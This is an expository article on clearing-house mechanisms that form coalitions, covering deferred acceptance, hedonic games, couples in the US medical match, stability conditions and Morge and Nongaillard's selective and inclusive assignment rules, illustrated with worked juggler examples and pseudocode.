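# Clearing-house mechanisms for forming coalitions: total satisfaction, fairness and stability

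## Agents, coalitions and the job of a clearing house

A clearing house is a central body that collects the preferences of many participants and uses a fixed rule to decide who goes with whom. The best-known examples assign new doctors to hospitals and pupils to schools. The same idea applies wherever people or programs have to form groups, such as students doing a joint coursework project or workshop guests choosing an afternoon outing. In these cases the participants often care about their company as well as the place or activity they get, which makes a good rule harder to find. The theory comes from game theory and computational social choice, a branch of computer science that studies algorithms for collective decisions.

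Both fields use the same few terms. An *agent* is a person or program that has preferences and needs a place in a group. A *coalition* is a group of agents placed together, in some models for one activity. A *matching* puts every agent in exactly one coalition, possibly a coalition of one. Many authors call a matching a partition.

### From preferences to an announcement

In the United States, a clearing house matches new doctors to residencies, the hospital training posts that are their first jobs. Graduating medical students interview for residencies and rank the programmes they visited, and the programmes rank the students. Both sides send their lists to the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches them using a version of deferred acceptance, an algorithm in which one side proposes and the other holds its best offers until the end. For the 2026 round, the NRMP (2026) counted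 48,050 applicants with a certified list and 44,344 posts. The algorithm filled 41,482 of the posts, and all matched applicants learned where they were going at the same time. A smaller follow-up procedure then offered most of the 2,862 empty posts to eligible applicants who still lacked one.

Whoever sets up a clearing house has to decide what to ask the agents. *Group Activity Selection Problem* (Darmann, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) describes a workshop whose organisers offer a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis competition on the free afternoon. If the organisers ask only for each guest's favourite activity, they may end up with two people sharing the cost of a bus and 48 players queuing for one table. Limits on numbers help only in part, because guests disagree about group size. Senior faculty might take the bus with four or five others, while graduate students cannot afford it with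 fewer than ten or so. Darmann and colleagues therefore propose asking guests for their preferences over pairs of an activity and a group size, though not over who else takes part.

Some organisers need a lower limit on group size as well as an upper one. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, give the example of hiking groups that must have four to seven members. Lower limits can make the task impossible whatever the agents prefer. For example, eight agents cannot be divided into groups of five to seven.

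### Why groups that form privately may do worse

Agents can form groups without a clearing house, but the process can go wrong. *What have we learned from market design?* (Roth, 2008) describes how this happened in the market for new doctors. From 1900 to 1945, hospitals competed for residents by hiring earlier and earlier, until some students had posts almost two years before they graduated, when neither side knew much about what it was getting. The medical schools then agreed to release no information about students before a set date. This stopped the race, but a hospital whose first choice deliberated and then declined often found that its next choices had already accepted posts elsewhere. Hospitals responded with "exploding" offers, which students had to answer at once, without knowing what other offers might come. Students and hospitals missed agreements that both would have liked, and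 broke some of those they had made. In the early 1950s the medical associations turned to a clearing house.

Roth draws three requirements from this and similar cases. A marketplace needs *thickness*, meaning that a large enough share of the possible participants come to it at the same time. It has to overcome *congestion*, so that they can consider enough alternatives before committing. And it has to be *safe* to use, compared with dealing outside it or resorting to burdensome strategic manoeuvres inside it. A clearing house can meet all three requirements, but Roth does not present it as the only way to do so. The North American market for new economists handles related problems with lighter measures and stays largely decentralised.

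A clearing house also has to attract participants, and the national kidney exchange platforms have drawn too few. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that hospitals arranged most of these transplants themselves rather than through the national platforms. Hospitals consider only part of the benefit their patients get from exchange, and the platforms reward hospitals poorly for submitting patients and donors. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing these problems could raise the number of transplants by 30 to 63 percent. They document the fragmentation directly, but their estimate of the gain depends on the assumptions of a calibrated model.

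### Hedonic games

Doctors in a matching market mostly care about which post they get. Couples who want two posts in the same area are an exception, and modelling them requires agents who care about company. Game theorists call a model in which each agent cares only about who is in its own coalition a *hedonic game*. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Greenberg and Dreze, 1980), where a player's utility (a number for how well off the player is) depends on what the player consumes and which coalition the player belongs to.

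Their analysis is also relevant to private group formation. A matching is *Pareto-optimal* if no other matching is better for some agent and worse for none. Greenberg and Dreze showed that coalitions may have to transfer goods to one another to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and that only quite restrictive assumptions rule this out. Groups that serve only their own members can therefore fail to reach such an outcome. Most later models leave out consumption, and with it the transfers, so agents care only about who is in their coalition.

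*Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) illustrates the restriction with three agents, who can form five partitions. Agent 1 is indifferent between the partition in which agents 2 and 3 pair up and the one in which all three are alone, because agent 1 is alone in both. The model therefore cannot represent envy of another group or rivalry with it.

Even so, preferences can be enormous. An agent among twenty belongs to 2¹⁹ possible coalitions, which is 524,288, and no one will rank that many. The usual shortcut is to assume that the game is *additively separable*: each agent *i* puts a number *v*ᵢ(*j*) on every other agent *j*, and its utility for a coalition *C* is the sum of the numbers for its companions,

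*u*ᵢ(*C*) = Σ *v*ᵢ(*j*), over all *j* in *C* other than *i*.

Being alone then gives 0, and each agent reports nineteen numbers instead of half a million. Agent *i* may like *j* more than *j* likes *i*. An additively separable game cannot express some preferences, such as those of an agent who enjoys the company of either of two rivals but not of both at once.

### Adding activities

Morge and Nongaillard (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Matching between Individuals and Activities*, consider agents' preferences over both activities and companions. Their intended application was a social network through which retired people would find others to go on holiday tours with, so as to reduce isolation. In their *individuals/activities problem*, each agent has an interest in every activity and an affinity for every other agent, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Users of the network describe themselves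 by features such as age and hobbies, and say which features attract or repel them in others. The software works out the affinities from these answers, so users do not have to score each other by hand.

Each activity has a *capacity*, the largest number of participants it can take. A matching is *sound* if no activity has more participants than its capacity. An agent assigned to no activity is *inactive*, which means it is alone and has utility 0. A matching is *individually rational* if no agent would be better off inactive. The matching that leaves every agent inactive is sound and individually rational, so at least one such matching always exists.

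Morge and Nongaillard add up an agent's affinities for its companions and divide the sum by the number of all other agents in the problem. The agent's utility is the average of this result and its interest in the activity. Because the divisor counts all other agents, not only those in the group, each additional companion the agent likes raises its utility. In their example of four jugglers, agent 3 has an interest of 0.5 in passing clubs and 0.25 in passing balls, and an affinity of −1 for agent 4. With three other agents, 4's company contributes −1/3. Passing clubs with 4 is therefore worth (0.5 − 0.33)/2, or about 0.08, and passing balls with 4 about −0.04. Agent 3 would rather pass clubs with 4 than do nothing, but would rather do nothing than pass balls with 4.

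The longer French version, *Procédure décentralisée d’affectation d’individus à des activités* (Morge and Nongaillard, 2018), does not specify how interest and affinity combine until its experiments. Adding the two is one simple choice, and it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Four jugglers and three matchings

This example again uses four jugglers, with simpler numbers invented for illustration. They choose between clubs and balls, and each activity has two places. Every agent values clubs at 5, balls at 1 and inactivity at 0. Agents 1 and 2 are friends, and each adds 3 if they share an activity. Agents 3 and 4 dislike each other, and each subtracts 2 if they share one. All other pairs add 0. Four agents with three options each make 3⁴ = 81 assignments. Of these, 18 put three or four jugglers on the same props, which leaves 63 sound matchings. Three of them show how a matching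 can meet one criterion but not another.

| Matching | Clubs | Balls | Inactive | Utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total | Minimum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 | 8, 8, 1, 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | 8, 8, −1, −1 | 14 | −1 | undefined |
| C | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | none | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 14 | 3 | about 3.46 |

In A, the two friends get 5 for the clubs and 3 for each other. Agent 3 has the balls alone and agent 4 is inactive. B also assigns agent 4 to the balls, so agents 3 and 4 each get 1 − 2 = −1. B is sound, but it is not individually rational, since both would rather be inactive. It is also not Pareto-optimal, because A is better for agents 3 and 4 and the same for agents 1 and 2.

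A and C are both Pareto-optimal. In A, the friends already have their best possible outcome, and agents 3 and 4 can do no better with what remains than to have one on the balls and one idle. In C, agent 1 or 2 could gain only by taking a place on the clubs, which would lower agent 3's or 4's utility from 3 to at most 1, and agents 3 and 4 cannot separate without one of them losing the clubs. Pareto-optimality therefore cannot be used to choose between the two matchings, although they treat the jugglers very differently. Morge and Nongaillard similarly judged the criterion not discriminating enough in their own example.

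A clearing house needs an overall measure to choose between outcomes. *Total satisfaction*, which economists call utilitarian welfare, is the sum of all agents' utilities. By this measure A is better than C, with 17 against 14. The sum doesn't show how utility is distributed, and it makes sense only if a utility of 5 means roughly the same for one agent as for another. *Minimum satisfaction*, or egalitarian welfare, is the utility of the worst-off agent. By this measure C, where every agent has at least 3, is better than A, where agent 4 has nothing.

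*Nash welfare* lies between the two. It is named after John Nash, whose solution to a two-agent bargaining problem maximizes the product of the agents' utilities. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) defines it as the geometric mean of all agents' utilities, which for *n* agents is the *n*th root of their product. For C this is the fourth root of 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144, about 3.46. If any agent has utility 0, as agent 4 does in A, the measure is 0. It is undefined for negative utilities because minus signs can cancel. In B, the two negative utilities would give a product of 64 and a mean of about 2.83, ranking B above A, although both agents whose utilities differ between A and B are better off in A.

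In the same example, a private scramble can produce a lower total satisfaction. If agents 1 and 3 arrive first and take the clubs, 2 and 4 are left with the balls. The utilities are then 5, 1, 5 and 1, for a total of 12 and a minimum of 1. Both A and C have a higher total, and C also has a higher minimum. Nobody behaved unreasonably, but the two friends had no way of pairing up before the places were taken.

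An activity model of this kind is still a hedonic game, but it is no longer additively separable. Darmann and colleagues showed how to translate activities into a hedonic game by adding a player for each activity. These players are indifferent to all company, and every real agent refuses any group that does not contain exactly one of them. In the juggling example, agent 1 must then prefer being alone to being with agent 2 without props, so agent 1's value for agent 2 would have to be negative. But agent 1 prefers clubs with agent 2 (8) to clubs alone (5), so the same value would also have to be positive. A theorem about additively separable games therefore need not hold when activities are included.

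A matching has to last as well as score well. It is *stable* if no agents, once they know their places, would leave for something they prefer.

A clearing house can check all 63 matchings for four jugglers. With twenty agents, the same three options and room for everyone in each, there are 3²⁰ matchings, about 3.5 billion, and there may be no better method than checking each one. A problem is *NP-hard* if no algorithm can solve all its large cases quickly unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The *approximation factor* of an algorithm is the largest possible ratio of the best value to the value the algorithm achieves, so a factor of 2 guarantees at least half the best value.

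Maximising any of the three measures is NP-hard in additively separable hedonic games. Pagano and Schlenga proved this for Nash welfare, and earlier work had proved it for the other two. They take the *n*th root of the product, the geometric mean, because it is better suited to measuring approximation. If every juggler got half of what C gives, the product would fall from 144 to 9, a factor of 16, and with *n* agents the factor would be 2ⁿ. The geometric mean would fall by a factor of 2 for any number of agents.

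## Deferred acceptance, and what changes when agents care about companions

Maximising any of the three measures is hard, but a stable matching is easy to find when agents care only about where they are placed, not who is placed with them. The method comes from *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013), a reprint of a 1962 article. Gale and Shapley started from two problems in college admissions. A college cannot tell how many applicants will accept its offers, and an applicant on one college's waiting list has to decide whether to settle for another. They proposed that each side rank the other and that a fixed procedure use the rankings to produce a matching.

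They called an assignment unstable if some applicant prefers another college to their assigned one, and that college prefers the applicant to someone it has admitted. Economists now call such an applicant and college a *blocking pair*.

### The procedure, round by round

One of Gale and Shapley's examples works as a case of four applicants and four colleges with one place each. Their rankings, best first, are:

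| Applicant | Ranks colleges | College | Ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | W, X, Y, Z | W | s, r, p, q |
| q | W, Z, Y, X | X | q, s, p, r |
| r | X, W, Y, Z | Y | s, p, q, r |
| s | Z, X, Y, W | Z | r, q, p, s |

All applicants first apply to their favourite college. Each college holds the best applicant it has seen so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A college that receives a better application drops the applicant it was holding. No college accepts anyone until the applications stop, which is why Gale and Shapley called the procedure *deferred acceptance*.

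| Round | New applications | Rejection | Held by W, X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p and q to W, r to X, s to Z | W rejects q | p, r, nobody, s |
| 2 | q to Z | Z rejects s | p, r, nobody, q |
| 3 | s to X | X rejects r | p, s, nobody, q |
| 4 | r to W | W rejects p | r, s, nobody, q |
| 5 | p to X | X rejects p | r, s, nobody, q |
| 6 | p to Y | none | r, s, p, q |

Applicant p gets a third choice and the other three applicants get second choices. This is the only stable matching in the example, and nobody on either side gets a first choice.

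The procedure always ends, because no applicant applies to the same college twice. With four applicants and four colleges, there can be at most 16 applications. Gale and Shapley gave a tighter limit of *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds for *n* applicants and *n* colleges. When *n* is 4, the limit is ten rounds, and another of their examples needs all ten.

Deferred acceptance never produces a blocking pair. If applicant p ends up at college Y but would rather be at W, then p applied to W before Y, and W rejected p in favour of someone it ranked higher. A college only replaces an applicant it holds with one it prefers, so W still prefers its final applicant to p. The same argument covers every applicant and college, including colleges with several places, which hold as many applicants as they have room for.

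Gale and Shapley also proved that every applicant does at least as well under this procedure as in any other stable matching. Call a college *possible* for an applicant if some stable matching sends the applicant there. Suppose a college rejects an applicant for whom it is possible, and consider the first time this happens. The college must be full of applicants it likes better, each of whom prefers it to every other college possible for them. A stable matching that placed the rejected applicant there would have to send at least one of these better applicants somewhere they like less. That applicant and the college would then form a blocking pair, which contradicts stability, so no college ever rejects an applicant for whom it is possible.

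If the colleges propose instead, they get their best stable matching. The outcome can differ widely depending on which side proposes. In another of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three people on each side, three of the six complete matchings are stable. One gives everyone on the first side their first choice and everyone on the second side their last choice. Another does the reverse, and the third gives everyone their second choice.

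### Leaving company out of the question

Deferred acceptance uses only the agents' rankings of places. The four jugglers all rank clubs above balls and balls above inactivity, so they submit identical lists. If the organiser gives priority in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, perhaps by date of registration, all four apply for the clubs, agents 1 and 2 keep them, and agents 3 and 4 move to the balls. This is matching B, which is not individually rational. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 gives the same result as the private scramble, and the order 3, 4, 1, 2 gives matching C. No order gives A, because A leaves a place at the balls empty and agent 4 has listed the balls above inactivity. The quality of the outcome therefore depends on a priority order that is unrelated to who likes whom.

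The organiser could ask about company as well, but then a stable matching may not exist. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 may form only pairs, and that each prefers any partner to none. Agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, agent 2 prefers 3 to 1, and agent 3 prefers 1 to 2. There are four matchings, and a pair blocks each of them:

| Matching | Blocking pair | Why both gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 alone | 2 and 3 | 2 prefers 3 to 1, and 3 was alone |
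| 2 with 3, 1 alone | 3 and 1 | 3 prefers 1 to 2, and 1 was alone |
| 3 with 1, 2 alone | 1 and 2 | 1 prefers 2 to 3, and 2 was alone |
| all alone | any two | both were alone |

Gale and Shapley gave an example in which four boys have to share two rooms. Each of the first three is the top choice of another of the three, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever shares with the fourth boy wants to leave, and one of the other two will always take him in, so no pairing is stable.

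Gale and Shapley's proof fails here because the agents are no longer divided into two sides. When applicants propose to colleges, the applicants' prospects only get worse as the procedure runs, and the colleges' only get better. In the cycle, agent 1 applies to 2 while holding an application from 3, so it is both an applicant and a recipient.

The limit to pairs also matters. Suppose each of three agents values its favourite companion at 2 and the other at 1, and adds these values together. A group of all three gives each agent 3, which is more than anyone can get in a pair, so the group is stable. However, allowing larger groups does not always help.

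### Couples in the medical match

Couples brought this problem into the American match for new doctors. In *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson describe how they rebuilt the match's algorithm. The clearing house had used a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance since 1951, eleven years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. But by 1996, 1,008 of its 24,749 applicants belonged to couples, who ranked pairs of posts instead of individual posts.

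A small example shows the difficulty. Ana and Ben are a couple who will accept posts only if Ana is at North hospital and Ben is at South. Carla is single and prefers North to South. Each hospital has one post and would rather fill it than leave it empty. North prefers Ana to Carla, and South prefers Carla to Ben.

Ana and Ben apply together, and North holds Ana while South holds Ben. Carla applies to North, which rejects her, and then to South, which drops Ben for her. Ana now has to withdraw from North, which rejected Carla to keep Ana and is left with nobody. If Carla moves to North, South is left empty, so the couple can return and the cycle repeats. No matching of these three applicants is stable. In the simple procedure a hospital never regrets a rejection, because it keeps whoever displaced the rejected applicant unless someone better applies. Roth and Peranson identify the loss of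 this guarantee as the source of the problem. Even when stable matchings exist with couples, there may be none that is best for all applicants, and different stable matchings may leave different people without a post.

The redesign began after many medical students in the mid-1990s came to believe that the match unfairly favoured hospitals. The old algorithm ran mostly with hospital programmes proposing, then searched for blocking pairs and repaired them one at a time. In 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned a new design in which applicants propose.

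The new algorithm starts with every post vacant and admits applicants one by one. Each newcomer applies down their list until a programme has a free post or prefers the newcomer to someone it holds. Anyone displaced then applies down their own list. If that person belongs to a couple, the partner also gives up their post, and the algorithm puts the partner's programme on a waiting stack. The couple then applies down its joint list and may displace two people at once. When no displaced applicants remain, the algorithm takes a programme from the stack. Every applicant who prefers that programme to their current post, and whom the programme prefers to its weakest match or to a vacancy, applies again from the top of their list. The next applicant enters only when no displaced applicants remain, the stack is empty, and there is no blocking pair among the people admitted so far.

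This process may never finish, as the example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows. The algorithm therefore logs vacated posts and detects a loop when an entry repeats. Roth and Peranson tested several processing orders on the real lists from 1993 to 1995. Loops were rarest when couples entered after all the single applicants, so they adopted that order. The order had little effect on the outcome, changing the posts of at most 12 of 22,937 applicants. Every version they tried found a stable matching.

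Roth and Peranson also ran the old and new algorithms on the lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Of about 111,000 applicants, 91 received a different result, and 65 of these did better under the new algorithm. The choice of proposing side thus mattered much less than the dispute had suggested. They attribute this to the fact that each applicant interviews at only a small fraction of the programmes, which leaves few ways to rearrange a stable matching. Their counts don't measure how much the difference mattered to the 91, and students argued that a different city could matter a great deal to an applicant, while a hospital might see little difference between two candidates. The board adopted the new algorithm in 1997, and the first match to use it took place in March 1998.

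The algorithm has worked well in practice, but it is not guaranteed to find a stable matching when one exists. Klaus, Klijn and Massó (2005), in *Some Things Couples always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings*, showed that it can fail to do so even when couples' preferences are "responsive", meaning that a better post for one partner always makes the couple better off. Couples made up only about 4 percent of applicants in the years Roth and Peranson studied, so their tests cannot show how the algorithm would perform in a market where most agents care about their companions.

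### Mutually favourite groups

For such markets, theorists have looked for conditions on preferences that rule out cycles. The relevant kind of stability extends the blocking pair to a *blocking coalition*, a group of any size whose members would all rather be together than stay where the matching puts them. A matching is *core stable* if it has no blocking coalition.

*Core in a Simple Coalition Formation Game* (Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez, 2001) shows that additive separability does not guarantee a core-stable matching, and neither does anonymity, under which agents care only about the size of their group. This remains true when further strong properties are added to either one. The paper then introduces the *top-coalition property*, which does guarantee a core-stable matching. A *top coalition* of a set of agents is a group within the set that every member likes at least as much as any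 other group they could form inside the set. A game has the top-coalition property if every non-empty set of its agents has a top coalition.

A clearing house can then build a core-stable matching by repeatedly finding a top coalition among the remaining agents, placing its members together and removing them, until no agents are left. No member of the first group can gain by leaving, so a blocking coalition cannot include any of them. Members of the second group could gain only by joining someone from the first, so they cannot be in a blocking coalition either, and the same argument applies to every later group. If agents have no ties in their preferences, this is the only core-stable matching, because in any other matching the members of the earliest group to be split up would block.

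In the juggling example, agents 1 and 2 with the clubs are a top coalition, because neither can get more than 8, so the method matches them first. Agents 3 and 4 remain, and each would most like to have the balls alone. If the clearing house breaks the tie in favour of agent 3, the outcome is matching A, and the method makes no provision for agent 4, who is inactive.

The cycle of three has no top coalition, since each agent's favourite partner prefers someone else. Banerjee and colleagues also gave a weaker sufficient condition. It allows some members of a group to prefer another group if they could form it only with members who are already content where they are. The order in which members are content must start with some who have no better group available.

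### Pairwise alignment

The top-coalition property guarantees stability but is not necessary for it. Pycia (2012), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, found a condition that is, in a particular sense, both necessary and sufficient. Preferences are *pairwise aligned* if any two agents rank the groups that contain both of them in the same order, leaving aside the group of all agents. If a firm would rather employ Ana alone than Ana and Ben, then Ana must also prefer to work there without Ben.

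An example in a 2010 draft of the article (Pycia, 2010) has two firms, f and g, and two workers, 1 and 2. Each group that forms produces some output and divides it by a fixed rule, and every agent wants as large a share as possible. Output differs between two states of the world, and everyone can observe the state before forming groups. One rule divides output equally. The other, Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, gives each member a share proportional to the utility that member would get from the whole output. The table lists each group's shares in the same order as its members.

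| Group | Equal, first state | Equal, second state | Kalai–Smorodinsky, first state | Kalai–Smorodinsky, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, 1, 2 | 13.0 each | 9.0 each | 14.2, 13.4, 11.4 | 9.4, 10.0, 7.5 |
| f, 1 | 13.5 each | 13.5 each | 13.1, 13.9 | 13.1, 13.9 |
| f, 2 | 12.5 each | 12.5 each | 13.9, 11.1 | 13.9, 11.1 |
| g, 1, 2 | 12.0 each | 14.3 each | 14.5, 11.7, 9.7 | 18.6, 13.0, 11.4 |
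| Stable matching | f with 1, g with 2 | g with 1 and 2, f alone | f with 1 and 2, g alone | none |

Equal shares align preferences, so the top-coalition method works on them directly. In the first state, f and worker 1 each earn the most, 13.5, by pairing with each other, which leaves g and worker 2 to pair up for a small output. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining breaks alignment in the first state because f prefers to employ both workers, while worker 1 prefers to be employed alone. In the second state it produces a cycle in which worker 1 would leave g's group for f, f would then drop worker 1 for worker 2, and worker 2 would go back to g together with worker 1.

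Pycia's theorem concerns a domain, which is a collection of possible sets of preferences. The domain must be *rich*, meaning roughly that any agent's ranking of a group can move up or down while comparisons among the other groups stay the same. Enough groups must also be able to form, which is guaranteed if any group may form or if there are at least two firms, each with room for two or more workers but not for all of them. Under these assumptions, every set of preferences in the domain has a stable matching if and only if every set is pairwise aligned.

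To show that alignment guarantees a stable matching, the proof uses the fact that alignment across a rich domain rules out a certain kind of cycle. In such a cycle, some member of each group also belongs to the next group and likes it at least as much, and at least one of these members strictly prefers it. A search for a mutually favourite group can start at any group and repeatedly move to one that some current member prefers. Without cycles, the search never returns to a group it has left, so it stops at a group that no member wants to leave. To show that alignment is necessary, the proof starts with two agents who disagree about two groups. Richness then allows some other preferences in the domain to place a third group between those groups and complete a cycle that leaves no stable matching.

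Alignment is therefore necessary for stability across the domain as a whole, but not in each case within it. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining has a stable matching in the first state, where preferences are not aligned, and none in the second, where they are. Preferences in the cycle of three agents are also aligned, because any two agents share only one possible pair and so have no shared coalitions to rank differently. The theorem does not apply to this cycle because only pairs may form. For a single set of preferences, the relevant test is whether it contains a cycle. In a supplement to the article, Pycia (2012) proved that preferences fit into some rich, aligned domain exactly when they contain no cycle.

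A clearing house that can influence how groups divide what they produce could use this result, since equal division and Nash's bargaining solution both always yield a stable matching. The organiser cannot use this approach when agents care about companions out of friendship or dislike, as the jugglers do.

### Classmates and school choice

In school choice, too, the standard models assume that students care only about the school. *Local non-bossiness* (2024) studies students who also care about their schoolmates. If they may have any preferences about who else attends, a stable matching may not exist. One does exist if every student puts the school first and considers schoolmates only when comparing matchings that assign the same school. The stable matchings are then exactly those of the standard model. Jugglers 3 and 4 fail this condition, since each would give up the balls to avoid the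 other.

Large markets can also have stable matchings when students care about their peers. Cox, Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Preferences in Centralized School Choice Markets*, point out that clearing houses often tell students to rank their true preferences but give them no way to express preferences about peers. They show that stable matchings still exist under mild conditions. An earlier version, *Do Peer Preferences Matter in School Choice Market Design?* (Cox, Fonseca and Pakzad-Hurson, 2021), models each student as a negligible part of the market. In that model, a stable matching exists if a small change in who goes where alters the rankings of only a few students, so that no single move can set off the kind of cycle that prevents a stable matching among three agents. Finding the matching is harder, because a student who submits one list of programmes has to guess who else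 will be at each, and deferred acceptance treats the list as correct even if the guesses are wrong.

The evidence comes from university admissions in New South Wales, Australia, from 2003 to 2016. Students there can see each programme's entry score from the previous year, and they submit a list of programmes before they learn their own score and can revise it afterwards. Cox and colleagues compared the two lists and found that after learning their scores, students dropped programmes whose scores were far above their own and added or moved up programmes with closer ones. When a programme's published score rose, fewer students with lower scores applied, while students with higher scores were no less likely to list it. They call these "big-fish" preferences, after the big fish in a little pond, and estimate that 25 percent of students would be in a different programme without them. Students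 might also leave off programmes where they expect a rejection, even if they don't care who their classmates are. This could explain part of the pattern, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis separates the two motives.

In other markets, families want stronger peers. Barseghyan, Clark and Coate (2019), in *Peer Preferences, School Competition, and the Effects of Public School Choice*, conclude that this preference weakens the case for school choice. Choosing a school takes effort, but the total supply of good classmates is fixed, so one family's gain in peers is another's loss. If peer preferences are strong, choice can even lower the quality of schools in richer neighbourhoods.

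Students in New South Wales learn from last year's intake, so the market adjusts from year to year. Cox and colleagues show that it is stable only once the mix of students in each programme stops changing. The scores of individual programmes had settled almost completely by the twelfth year in the data. But programmes kept opening and closing, mostly low-scoring ones, which destabilised the lower part of the market and left the top largely unaffected. The instability was associated with higher drop-out rates and affected poorer students most. The 2021 version of their paper proposes making the adjustment within a single year. The clearing house would divide students into small groups that report their preferences in turn, each after seeing the likely intake so far, and only a small fraction of students would have to submit a second list. According to its analysis, this would produce a stable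 matching in New South Wales, and opening or closing programmes would not disrupt it because students would no longer rely on the previous year's intake.

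## The selective and inclusive rules for forming groups around activities

Deferred acceptance needs each college to rank its applicants, but activities have no such ranking. Morge and Nongaillard still have agents propose, but they replace the colleges' rankings with a test that compares how satisfied different groups of participants would be. Their selective rule applies this test at every proposal, while their inclusive rule applies it only when a newcomer would push the activity over its capacity.

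### The selective rule

Every agent starts out inactive and *free*, meaning it is still looking for a place. It ranks the activities it finds attractive (those in which its interest is at least 0) from most to least interesting, regardless of who else takes part.

A free agent proposes to the first activity on its list and joins if the activity has no participants. If there are participants, the clearing house scores the groups it could form from them and the newcomer, and keeps the group with the highest score. The organiser decides in advance whether the score is the group's total satisfaction or the satisfaction of its worst-off member. Anyone left out, whether the newcomer or an earlier participant, removes the activity from its list and tries the next one. An agent whose list runs out stays inactive.

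```
SELECTIVE RULE

for each agent i:
    make i inactive and free
    list(i) = activities i finds attractive, most interesting first

while some agent is free:
    pick a free agent i
    if list(i) is empty:
        leave i inactive for good; i is no longer free
    else:
        a = first activity on list(i)
        g = agents now at a
        candidates = all non-empty subgroups of g + i
                     with at most capacity(a) members
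        best = candidate with the highest score at a
        for each agent j in g + i who is not in best:
            make j inactive and free
            remove a from list(j)
        place the agents in best at a; they are no longer free
```

Suppose juggler 1 has the clubs alone when juggler 2 proposes to join. With total satisfaction as the score, either juggler alone scores 5 and the pair scores 16, so juggler 2 joins. The test depends only on the score at that activity, so it does not account for what happens to an agent who is turned away or to the groups at other activities.

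### Why the exact version is slow

If there are *k* members, counting the participants and the newcomer, they can form 2^*k* − 1 non-empty subgroups, since each member can be in or out. With 20 participants and one newcomer, that is 2,097,151 subgroups for a single proposal. The exact version checks every subgroup because the value of keeping one member depends on which others stay, so it cannot evaluate members one at a time.

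Morge and Nongaillard's faster version expels at most one agent per proposal. Only the choice of candidates changes:

```
        candidates = g + i, and g + i without any one of its members,
                     except groups that are empty or exceed capacity(a)
```

There are now at most *k* + 1 candidates, which is 22 in the case of 20 participants and a newcomer.

The faster version can miss the best group. Suppose two friends are at an activity with three places. Each has an interest of 1 in it and adds 2 for the other's company, so their total is 6. A newcomer has an interest of 10, but the newcomer and each friend subtract 4 for each other's company. All three together would total 0, the newcomer with one friend 3, and the newcomer alone 10. The exact version therefore expels both friends at once and admits the newcomer. The faster version can expel only one friend in a step, which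 would not beat 6, so it refuses the newcomer. Whether the exact version does better overall depends on what the two friends find after they are expelled.

### The inclusive rule

The selective rule can leave a place empty while an agent who likes the activity remains idle, because the participants score higher without that agent. This is awkward for an organiser who wants to bring isolated people together, as Morge and Nongaillard did. Their inclusive rule admits every newcomer if there is room.

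```
INCLUSIVE RULE

for each agent i:
    make i inactive and free
    list(i) = activities i finds attractive, most interesting first

while some agent is free:
    pick a free agent i
    if list(i) is empty:
        leave i inactive for good; i is no longer free
    else:
        a = first activity on list(i)
        g = agents now at a
        if g has fewer than capacity(a) members:
            place i at a; i is no longer free
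        else:
            candidates = g + i without any one of its members
            best = candidate with the highest score at a
            j = the agent in g + i who is not in best
            make j inactive and free
            remove a from list(j)
            place the agents in best at a; they are no longer free
```

Each test now removes exactly one agent, who may be the newcomer. The exact and faster versions no longer differ much in the computation they need, because the rule never considers a group smaller than the capacity.

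Morge and Nongaillard's published listing contains a slip at the step where a newcomer joins without a test. That step records the newcomer's group as the newcomer alone, even if others are already at the activity. The tests take the participants from a separate record, so the slip does not change who joins which activity.

### Why both rules end

As in deferred acceptance, no agent proposes to the same activity twice, so *m* agents can make at most *m* × *n* proposals to *n* activities. For the four jugglers, the maximum is eight.

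Morge and Nongaillard prove the same thing by adding the number of entries left on all the lists to the number of free agents. This sum falls by one at every step:

- If an agent takes a place and nobody leaves, there is one free agent fewer.
- If the group refuses a newcomer, one entry disappears from the newcomer's list.
- If the group admits a newcomer and expels *r* others, *r* entries disappear, *r* agents become free and the newcomer stops being free.
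- If an agent has an empty list, it stops being free.

The sum starts at 12 for the jugglers and cannot go below 0. The outcome is also sound, since neither rule places more agents at an activity than the activity can take.

### Both rules on the four jugglers

Suppose the jugglers propose in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, as in Morge and Nongaillard's worked example. All four prefer the clubs. Scores often tie, and ties go to the larger group, then to the group with more of the current participants, then to the group with the lower-numbered agents. The table shows the scores that decide each test.

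| Proposal | Selective, total satisfaction | Selective, minimum satisfaction | Inclusive, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to clubs | 4 joins | 4 joins | 4 joins |
| 3 to clubs | 3 joins 4 (6 against 5) | Group refuses 3 (3 against 5) | 3 joins, no test |
| 2 to clubs | 2 replaces 4 (10 against 6) | 2 joins 4 (5 either way) | 2 replaces 4 (10 against 6, or 5 against 3) |
| 1 to clubs | 1 replaces 3 (16 against 10) | 1 replaces 4 (8 against 5) | 1 replaces 3 (16 against 10, or 8 against 5) |
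| 3 to balls | 3 joins | 3 joins | 3 joins |
| 4 to balls | Group refuses 4 (−2 against 1) | Group refuses 4 (−1 against 1) | 4 joins, no test |
| Outcome | A | A | B |

The selective rule reaches matching A under either score. The inclusive rule puts 4 with 3 at the balls and so reaches B.

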